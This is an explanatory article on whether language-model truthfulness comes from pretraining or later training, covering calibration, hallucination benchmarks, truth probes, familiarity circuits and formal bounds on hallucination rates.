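# Can truthfulness be added to a language model after pretraining, or must it be built into the training objective?

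## What truthfulness means and where in training it could come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models in stages, first on general text and then on examples and rewards that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Fully trained models still state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers disagree about which stage causes this and which stage could fix it.

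OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

The made-up dissertation title could be the fault of different parts of training. The real title is on the public record, so pretraining could be at fault for not storing it in the model. The later stages could be at fault for not teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to questions of this kind. Or the problem may be training a model to produce plausible text at all, since a made-up title is plausible text.

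### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

Truthfulness means stating what is true, avoiding what is false, and showing uncertainty where the model does not know. Honesty is narrower and requires only that a model state what it represents as true, whether or not it is right. Factual accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are correct.

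Many people believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, but medical studies have not supported this. Suppose a model has absorbed the popular belief and internally represents the link as real. If a user asks whether the link exists and the model answers "yes", it is honest but wrong. Answering "no" because the user clearly wants that answer would be accurate but dishonest. Answering "I don't know" is abstention, which avoids a falsehood but adds nothing to factual accuracy. For this model, it would also be dishonest, because the model does represent an answer.

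Now suppose the model answers "yes, with 70% confidence". A single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. But if about 700 of a thousand answers that the model gave with 70% confidence are right, its confidence is calibrated, and the mistake about knuckles is one of the other 300.

That is calibration of confidence in an answer. The same word also describes a property of the model's text distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the next word. A text distribution is calibrated if, wherever the model gives some word a probability of 0.7, that word really does come next about 70% of the time. In symbols, with $p$ any probability:

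$$\text{text distribution:}\quad \Pr(\text{the word comes next} \mid \text{the model gives it } p) = p$$

$$\text{confidence in an answer:}\quad \Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{the model states } p) = p$$

A model's calibration about text can differ widely from its calibration about facts. Suppose seven in ten web pages on knuckle cracking contain the claim that it causes arthritis (the figure is invented). A model with a perfectly calibrated text distribution would give that claim a probability of 0.7 as a continuation. This is exactly right as a forecast of what web pages contain, but far too high as a degree of confidence that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. The two kinds of calibration nearly coincide where writers are mostly correct, but differ where writers share a mistake.

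A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a model, though usage varies. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers from major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The distinction matters because an answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" gives readers a reason to check it, while a confident falsehood comes with no such warning.

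Kim and colleagues divide hallucinations further, using a test relevant to what later training could fix. They reword a question without adding hints, vary the settings for generating text, and check whether the model ever answers correctly. If it does, the information was in the model, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every version produces a confident error, they call it a "confabulation" and assume the information is absent or inaccessible. About ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. The existing remedies they tested worked far better on semantic illusions. A confabulation label is still provisional, because another rewording might produce the correct answer.

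### What each stage of training does

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens and $p_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a model with internal weights $\theta$ assigns, training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

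$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model's loss on the actual next token is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue such passages, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibrated predictions of text. Truth affects these predictions only to the extent that it shapes what people write. As OpenAI points out, the statements in the text are not labelled true or false. Kalai and co-authors also prove that this kind of training leads to some errors. The last part of pretraining, often on selected data, is called midtraining. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

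Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example prompts with good answers, and the model trains to reproduce the answers. The loss is normally the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but computed only on the answers. So the model is still imitating text, though the text is much more carefully chosen. It learns to imitate "I don't know" the same way as any other answer, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model had the information.

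Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on text to copy. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a person or a program assigns a reward $r(x, y)$, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. What the model learns depends heavily on $r$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention.

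Developers can also reward calibration by having the model state a confidence $c$ with its answer and grading $c$ with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best expected score when the stated probability is the true one. One example is squared error, where the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. For a model whose real chance of being right is 0.7, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$. This is smallest at $c = 0.7$, so overstating or understating confidence raises the average penalty.

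### When to train for truth, and what to reward

Whether truthfulness can be added after pretraining or must be built into the training objective is really two questions, one about when to train for truthfulness and one about which objective to use. A training objective is the quantity that a stage of training maximises or minimises, and every stage has one, including those after pretraining. A developer can change the timing and the objective independently.

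| Method | When it acts | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on general text | Pretraining | Matching what people wrote |
| Next-token prediction on text selected for reliability | Pretraining or midtraining | Matching what reliable writers wrote |
| A different pretraining target, which some researchers propose | Pretraining | Estimating what is true |
| Supervised fine-tuning on verified answers | Post-training | Matching the verified answer |
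| RLHF | Post-training | Answers that people are predicted to prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward | Post-training | Right answers, with nothing for abstention |
| Reinforcement learning for calibrated answers | Post-training | Stated confidence that fits the chance of being right |
| Activation steering | While the model generates text | Nothing, since no weights change |

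The title question combines two choices, when in training to intervene and whether to change the objective. A company that removes unreliable pages from its pretraining data intervenes early but keeps the same objective. Reinforcement learning for calibrated answers happens after pretraining and changes the objective. If it works well, that counts against the claim that truthfulness has to come from pretraining, but it also supports the people who say that imitation and approval are the wrong things to reward. Treating the title question as a single choice makes it hard to say which side such a result favours.

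Activation steering doesn't fit neatly into the table because it doesn't train the model itself. Researchers add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it is generating text. They often find the vector using a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, for example to separate true statements from false ones.

### Tests of truthfulness

The best-known early test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, for example about knuckle cracking. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal counts. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared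 with 94% for people.

Larger models did better on most tests of the time, but on TruthfulQA the largest were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training text because people often write them. A larger model fits its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it. As a check, they also asked plain trivia questions of a similar form. The larger models did better on these, so the style of the questions is unlikely to explain the result. They concluded that fine-tuning with objectives other than imitating web text was more promising than making models bigger.

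That result is specific to its time, because the models of 2021 had little or no post-training of the kind that assistants now receive. The questions have also been public for five years, long enough to appear in training data together with their answers. The idea of an imitative falsehood is still more useful than the scores, but it explains only part of the problem. For example, a model that gets the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong can't be imitating a widespread misconception, because there isn't one about that title.

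SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests for errors like the dissertation one. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, and graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

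The AA-Omniscience benchmark builds this concern into its score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of the developers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Models answer without tools, so they cannot look anything up.

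The net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, loses almost a full point on average, while the same guess carries no penalty under a score that counts only correct answers.

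The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high effort setting, answers 58% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore answers about 5 wrongly (11% of the remaining 42) and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 37. A model that got 90 of the 100 right and 5 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 50%, even though it gave the user the same number of false answers.

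The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the correct answer. It has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. The grading also has no separate category for wrong answers that come with a warning, which Kim and colleagues would not count as hallucinations.

### Where leading models stood in late 2026

The rate differs widely between companies. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

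A model can know a great deal and still have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79% correct, and on net score, with 67. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, a hallucination rate of very roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer than half as many wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. Which model is more truthful depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a missing one. The net score is based on the assumption that one wrong answer cancels one right answer.

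Secondary reports give different hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) doesn't name an effort setting and presents its figure as how often the model hallucinates. Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort, which is probably the same measurement, and the 11% figure is for high effort. Neither number is a share of all questions.

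None of these rates shows which stage of training produced the differences. The gap between Carbon's two settings shows how much the rate can vary within a single model, even though the settings are supposed to differ only in how much the model reasons before answering. Size doesn't reliably predict the rate either. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than most of the largest systems. The order of the companies has also changed since the benchmark first appeared, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Between versions, a company may change its pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and rewards at once, and a benchmark score measures only the combined effect. To attribute a difference to one stage, researchers have to start from the same base model and vary only the later training,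 or keep the later training fixed and vary what came before it.

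## The view that pretraining already teaches the model what is true

Some researchers think a language model learns to separate true statements from false ones during pretraining. To predict text well, it has to absorb many facts, and it also helps to register whether the passage so far is accurate, since an encyclopedia entry and a conspiracy theory continue differently. On this view, the model still writes falsehoods because pretraining rewards it for matching text, true or not. Post-training then only has to get the model to use a distinction it already has, and the pretraining objective can stay as it is.

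### Asking a model about its own answers

Much of the early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They mostly tested models that had no post-training, the largest with 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. This calibration improved with model size. It was good even on TruthfulQA, where larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones when the prompt listed the options.

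They then had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, a new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

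When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Ranking the given options is easier than recognising that all of them are wrong, and a model that lacks a fact needs to do the harder task.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The target for each trivia question was the fraction of the model's 30 answers that were correct. They measured how often a model gave a higher prediction to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't, so guessing would score 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories. Adding stories and other tasks to the training raised the story score to 0.85.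 The transfer from trivia to arithmetic suggests that the model already had some general sense of what it could answer. But this training adjusted the whole network, so the experiment can't show how much of that sense came from pretraining.

### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested base models more widely and proposed an explanation. They measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

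Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if it moved some probability away from its favourite answer, in all its wordings, and towards the others. With $c$ for the confidence and $a$ for the accuracy, the part of the average loss that changes is

$$\ell(c) = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

This is smallest at $c = a$. With $a = 0.6$, it is about 0.696 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.673 at 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds improvements that are easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but only partly proven. The improvement is easy to learn only if, before it writes the first word, the model can tell roughly which answers it will give.

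More than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using maths problems, trivia and SimpleQA. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. On maths problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. This is consistent with the theory, because a model can't predict an answer it still has to work out. Some kinds of post-training also made calibration worse.

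This is good evidence that base models carry usable information about their own uncertainty. But that information is in the spread of 50 answers, and a user normally sees only one. If a model gives 50 different birthdays for the same person, its confidence is suitably low, yet each answer can still read as a statement of fact. Calibration is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. And since the loss compares the model's answers with those in its training text, the explanation doesn't cover shared mistakes like the one about knuckle cracking.

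### Truth probes and facts that models don't state

Researchers can also bypass the model's answers and look at its activations. To build a truth probe, they collect statements labelled true or false, run each one through the model and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers $h$. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

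is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The model itself doesn't change. The vector $w$ is often called a truth direction, since moving the activations along it raises the probe's score. The researchers choose the best layer on a second set of statements and test the probe on a third, whose facts were not in the training set. A high score on the third set means that the activations contain something that goes along with truth. That could be truth itself, or something related, such as how familiar a statement is.

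Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models encode facts that they don't state. They took about 1,700 questions asking who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label an artist records for or who wrote a book. Each of three models wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities, P(True) or a probe.

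One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
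| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

In all eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher probe score, even though "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples. It has the higher output probability in only three. But both correct answers have probe scores below one half, so the probe would reject them if that were the cut-off. It is therefore better at ranking candidate answers than at judging whether any one of them is correct.

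Across the three models, the probe detected 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it, so a model's activations can contain information about a fact that is absent from everything it writes. Kim and colleagues, who test whether rewording a question ever produces the right answer, would probably class many of these errors as confabulations.

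The practical gain was smaller. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and picking the one with the highest probe score from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, which requires already knowing the answer. All three models had been through post-training, so the study doesn't show directly what a base model contains.

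### How a truth direction could form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on text produces a truth direction because false statements tend to appear together. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of the events they were sure about as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels concern events, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims, but it fits the common experience that unreliable pages tend to contain several errors.

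If falsehoods cluster, a model that notices one can better predict what follows. The researchers built a toy model to show how this could work. Each training text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, for example "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised every capital but ignores whether the first pair is correct can't do better than give "Tokyo" a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair can tell which kind of text it is reading. When there are many possible capitals, checking saves this many bits on the last token:

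$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The toy network has one layer, and it does the check by cancellation. When it reads "France", it adds a vector that favours "Paris" as output and subtracts the vector for "France" as input. When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse, adding the input vector for the country Paris belongs to and subtracting the output vector for "Paris". The network learns how strongly to weight each of these four vectors. If every weight is 1, the contributions from a country $x$ and a capital $y$ add up to

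$$\big[\text{in}(\text{country of } y) - \text{in}(x)\big] + \big[\text{out}(\text{capital of } x) - \text{out}(y)\big]$$

where "in" and "out" stand for the input and output vectors. If $y$ is the correct capital of $x$, both brackets are zero and nothing is left. A false pair leaves a vector of length 2.

The network then applies layer normalisation, which rescales its total activation to a fixed length. After a true pair, little is left over from the first half of the text, so rescaling magnifies the stored answer to "Japan" and the network confidently predicts "Tokyo". After a false pair, what is left over takes up much of the fixed length, so the network spreads its probability across more answers. The researchers prove that in this network a linear boundary can separate true texts from false ones only after the rescaling.

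They also trained small networks in which every weight could change, with 99% of the texts true. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 steps, quite suddenly. In this version it never appeared if all the texts were true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases.

In a real model, Llama-3-8B, a probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy from the middle layers on. The correct ending of a test sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues partly reversed this effect by adding a vector along the truth direction. They present their mechanism as one possible way a truth direction could arise, and they don't expect large models to work exactly this way.

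The toy model supports the idea that predicting text can teach a network to tell true from false, but "true" here means whatever the training text usually pairs with a subject, including common misconceptions. The network also uses its truth signal to predict falsehoods better, lowering the probability of the correct answer when it detects that a text is unreliable, as its training objective requires. Having the signal therefore doesn't make a model truthful. A step after pretraining would have to change how the model uses it.

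### The "can't answer" circuit

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what such a change might look like. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features, patterns of activation that researchers can match to a meaning, switch one another on and off inside the model. They found that the model declines to answer by default and answers only when something suppresses that default, as Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. They had expected to find something that makes the model decline when it lacks an answer.

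By default, a question activates features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that". If the question contains a name the model recognises, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers from whatever it has stored about that name. If the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

A model can recognise a name without having the particular fact it is asked for. When that happens, its default of declining to answer switches off anyway, and it produces something plausible. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* notes that this could explain why models invent details about well-known people while declining questions about obscure ones. It may also be why a chatbot made up titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, since Kalai is widely published, though nobody has traced the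 circuit in that case.

The researchers also caused the error on purpose. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers injected a signal of familiarity into the model's activations, it invented facts about him.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions that are easier to interpret. Pushing activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about people it had learned about, or make up details about people it hadn't. They found the directions in the base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model learned to recognise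 names in pretraining, and that post-training linked this recognition to refusing. It is probably the clearest example of the split between pretraining and post-training that this view proposes.

However, a model can recognize an entity even when the facts it has stored about that entity are wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with the recognition features still works on this wrong fact.

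### Do probes measure truth?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that the usual truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, so that the support for a statement and for its negation always adds up to 1. A model has no grounds for either when a sentence uses invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", but an ordinary probe still has to pick one. The second is that human labels show what the model has learned. A sentence that places Bissau in Congo is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau has no information about it, and a probe trained on such sentences may learn the researchers' labels instead of the model's own knowledge. The third is that the relevant information always reaches the last token of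 a sentence, which is the only token most probes read.

"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" introduces a probe that examines every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. Tests on 16 open models used statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Common probes failed to find a reliable direction for truth that carried over between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model whether a statement was true. The signals for truth and falsehood were not symmetric, and statements that were neither had a distinct signal.

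These results count against the idea that the model represents truth on a single scale from false to true. They weaken the broader claim that the activations contain information about truth less, because the new probe also relies on such information. Gekhman and colleagues had also avoided part of the problem with labels by training their probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly and comparing different answers to the same question. A separate signal for "neither" would even support the view, since a model that is meant to abstain needs to detect such cases.

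### What is true and what sounds true

A probe or a prompt can score well on ordinary facts by tracking plausibility, because most true statements also sound true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates truth from plausibility. They showed base models correctly labeled examples of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". Then they asked for labels on claims that a model would get wrong if it went by what sounds true: 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that the North Star is the brightest star in the night sky (an example from the May 2026 version of the study).

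They ran the test on four open models, using checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) has hundreds of checkpoints, and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) has more than 40. To avoid formatting errors, they compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" directly, and they averaged over four random choices of examples.

As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between labelling by truth and labelling by plausibility. A related arithmetic test shows how abrupt such switches can be. The answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, so the model could either continue the sequence or work out the next sum. OLMo3-32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

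General noise is unlikely to explain the swings, because scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same checkpoints. A single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models used the general way more often, but on harder tasks they also switched between the two.

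This is a problem for the view that pretraining gives a model a settled preference for truth, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the distinction between what is true and what sounds true. The example claims fit two rules equally well, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", so the test measures which rule a checkpoint picks up. A checkpoint that fails may still contain the information that a slightly earlier one used. Fine-tuning has a similar ambiguity. If all the verified answers in a training set also sound plausible, a model can fit them by learning either rule, and which one it learns may depend on when pretraining stopped.

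Wen and colleagues found that the point at which pretraining stops matters for other abilities. They picked one checkpoint of OLMo3-32B that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, and gave both the same post-training. After post-training on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one 29.8%. They didn't run this comparison for truthfulness.

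### What an internal signal can and can't do

A developer could use a signal for truth or familiarity to pick the best of several answers that a model has written, attach a confidence level to an answer, or tell the model when to abstain. All of these uses depend on the model having been trained on the fact often enough. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this dependence by inventing 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuning eight open models on ten differently worded sentences for each. As training went on, they checked whether the models could produce a fact when asked, and whether they could recognise it as correct and reject a false alternative.

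Models in every family could recognize an answer before they could produce it. For a while, a model could confirm a cure that it couldn't yet name, which may explain some of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. With too little exposure, neither ability appeared. Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash when they asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models did best on recent events and on subjects people write about a lot. For lottery numbers, which few people write about, they didn't fully master both abilities for any year.

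Recognition also fails when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom do either.

No such signal can recover a fact the model never learned. A probe uses only the model's activations, which depend only on its weights and the prompt. If neither contains someone's birthday or anything to infer it from, the activations can't favour the right date over the other 364, except by luck. A well-calibrated model would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Later training could teach it to abstain when the probabilities are this evenly spread, but to give the right date it would need the information from somewhere else, such as more training text or a search.

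## The view that later training and tests reward guessing

If base models already carry usable signals of uncertainty, post-training should be able to teach them to abstain when they don't know an answer. Assistants often guess anyway, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute to how developers evaluate models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper appeared in *Nature* after OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, released an earlier version in 2025. They argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods unavoidable in a base model, and that later training could remove them. But developers compare models mostly by accuracy, and a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. On this view, truthfulness can come after pretraining if developers stop rewarding guesses.

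### From writing text to judging it

Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a text true if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this classifier makes many mistakes, a model fitted to its training text must also write many falsehoods.

Take a finite set of plausible texts, with $V$ the valid ones and $E$ the erroneous ones. The training text contains no errors, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The classifier faces a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from $E$, all equally likely. Its cutoff is $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

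$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes is erroneous.
- $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid to erroneous texts. It is small for birthdays, since every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
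- $\delta$ is the calibration gap. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the cutoff. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to $T$ and the share of the training distribution that $T$ makes up.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. It accepts an error only if the model writes that error with probability above $1/|E|$. Each error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

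Suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Each of those texts can have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones have at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. The rest of the 30% must be on errors. This calculation produces the factor of two and the two subtracted terms.

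### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

The bound says little about a model with a large $\delta$, so the argument depends on pretraining making $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text above the cutoff by a factor $s$, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L(s) = -p(T)\log s + \log\big(1 - \hat p(T) + s\,\hat p(T)\big)$$

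and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, which is the calibration gap with a sign. If the model puts 60% of its probability above the cutoff but only 50% of the training text lies there, the slope is 0.1, and shrinking those probabilities slightly lowers the loss. Training that can find such a simple adjustment will keep making it until the gap nearly closes. Nakkiran and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why base models have calibrated confidence in their answers.

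A small gap is a weak requirement, because even a model that knew nothing and gave every plausible text the same probability would have a gap of zero. The proof also applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, not just to transformers or models that predict one word at a time, as noted in OpenAI's 2025 preprint.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only know them by having seen them. Adam Tauman Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), had already shown that calibrated models get such facts wrong at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The *Nature* article extends this result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $sr$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by $N$, then with at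 least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday.

In the standard example, 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, so about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people missing from the training set. The classifier can do no better than a coin toss for those people, so its misclassification rate is about 10%, and doubling that gives 20%. The term for the number of wrong dates subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the term for sample size subtracts about 1.5 if the training set has 100 million birthday statements (an invented number).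 A calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time.

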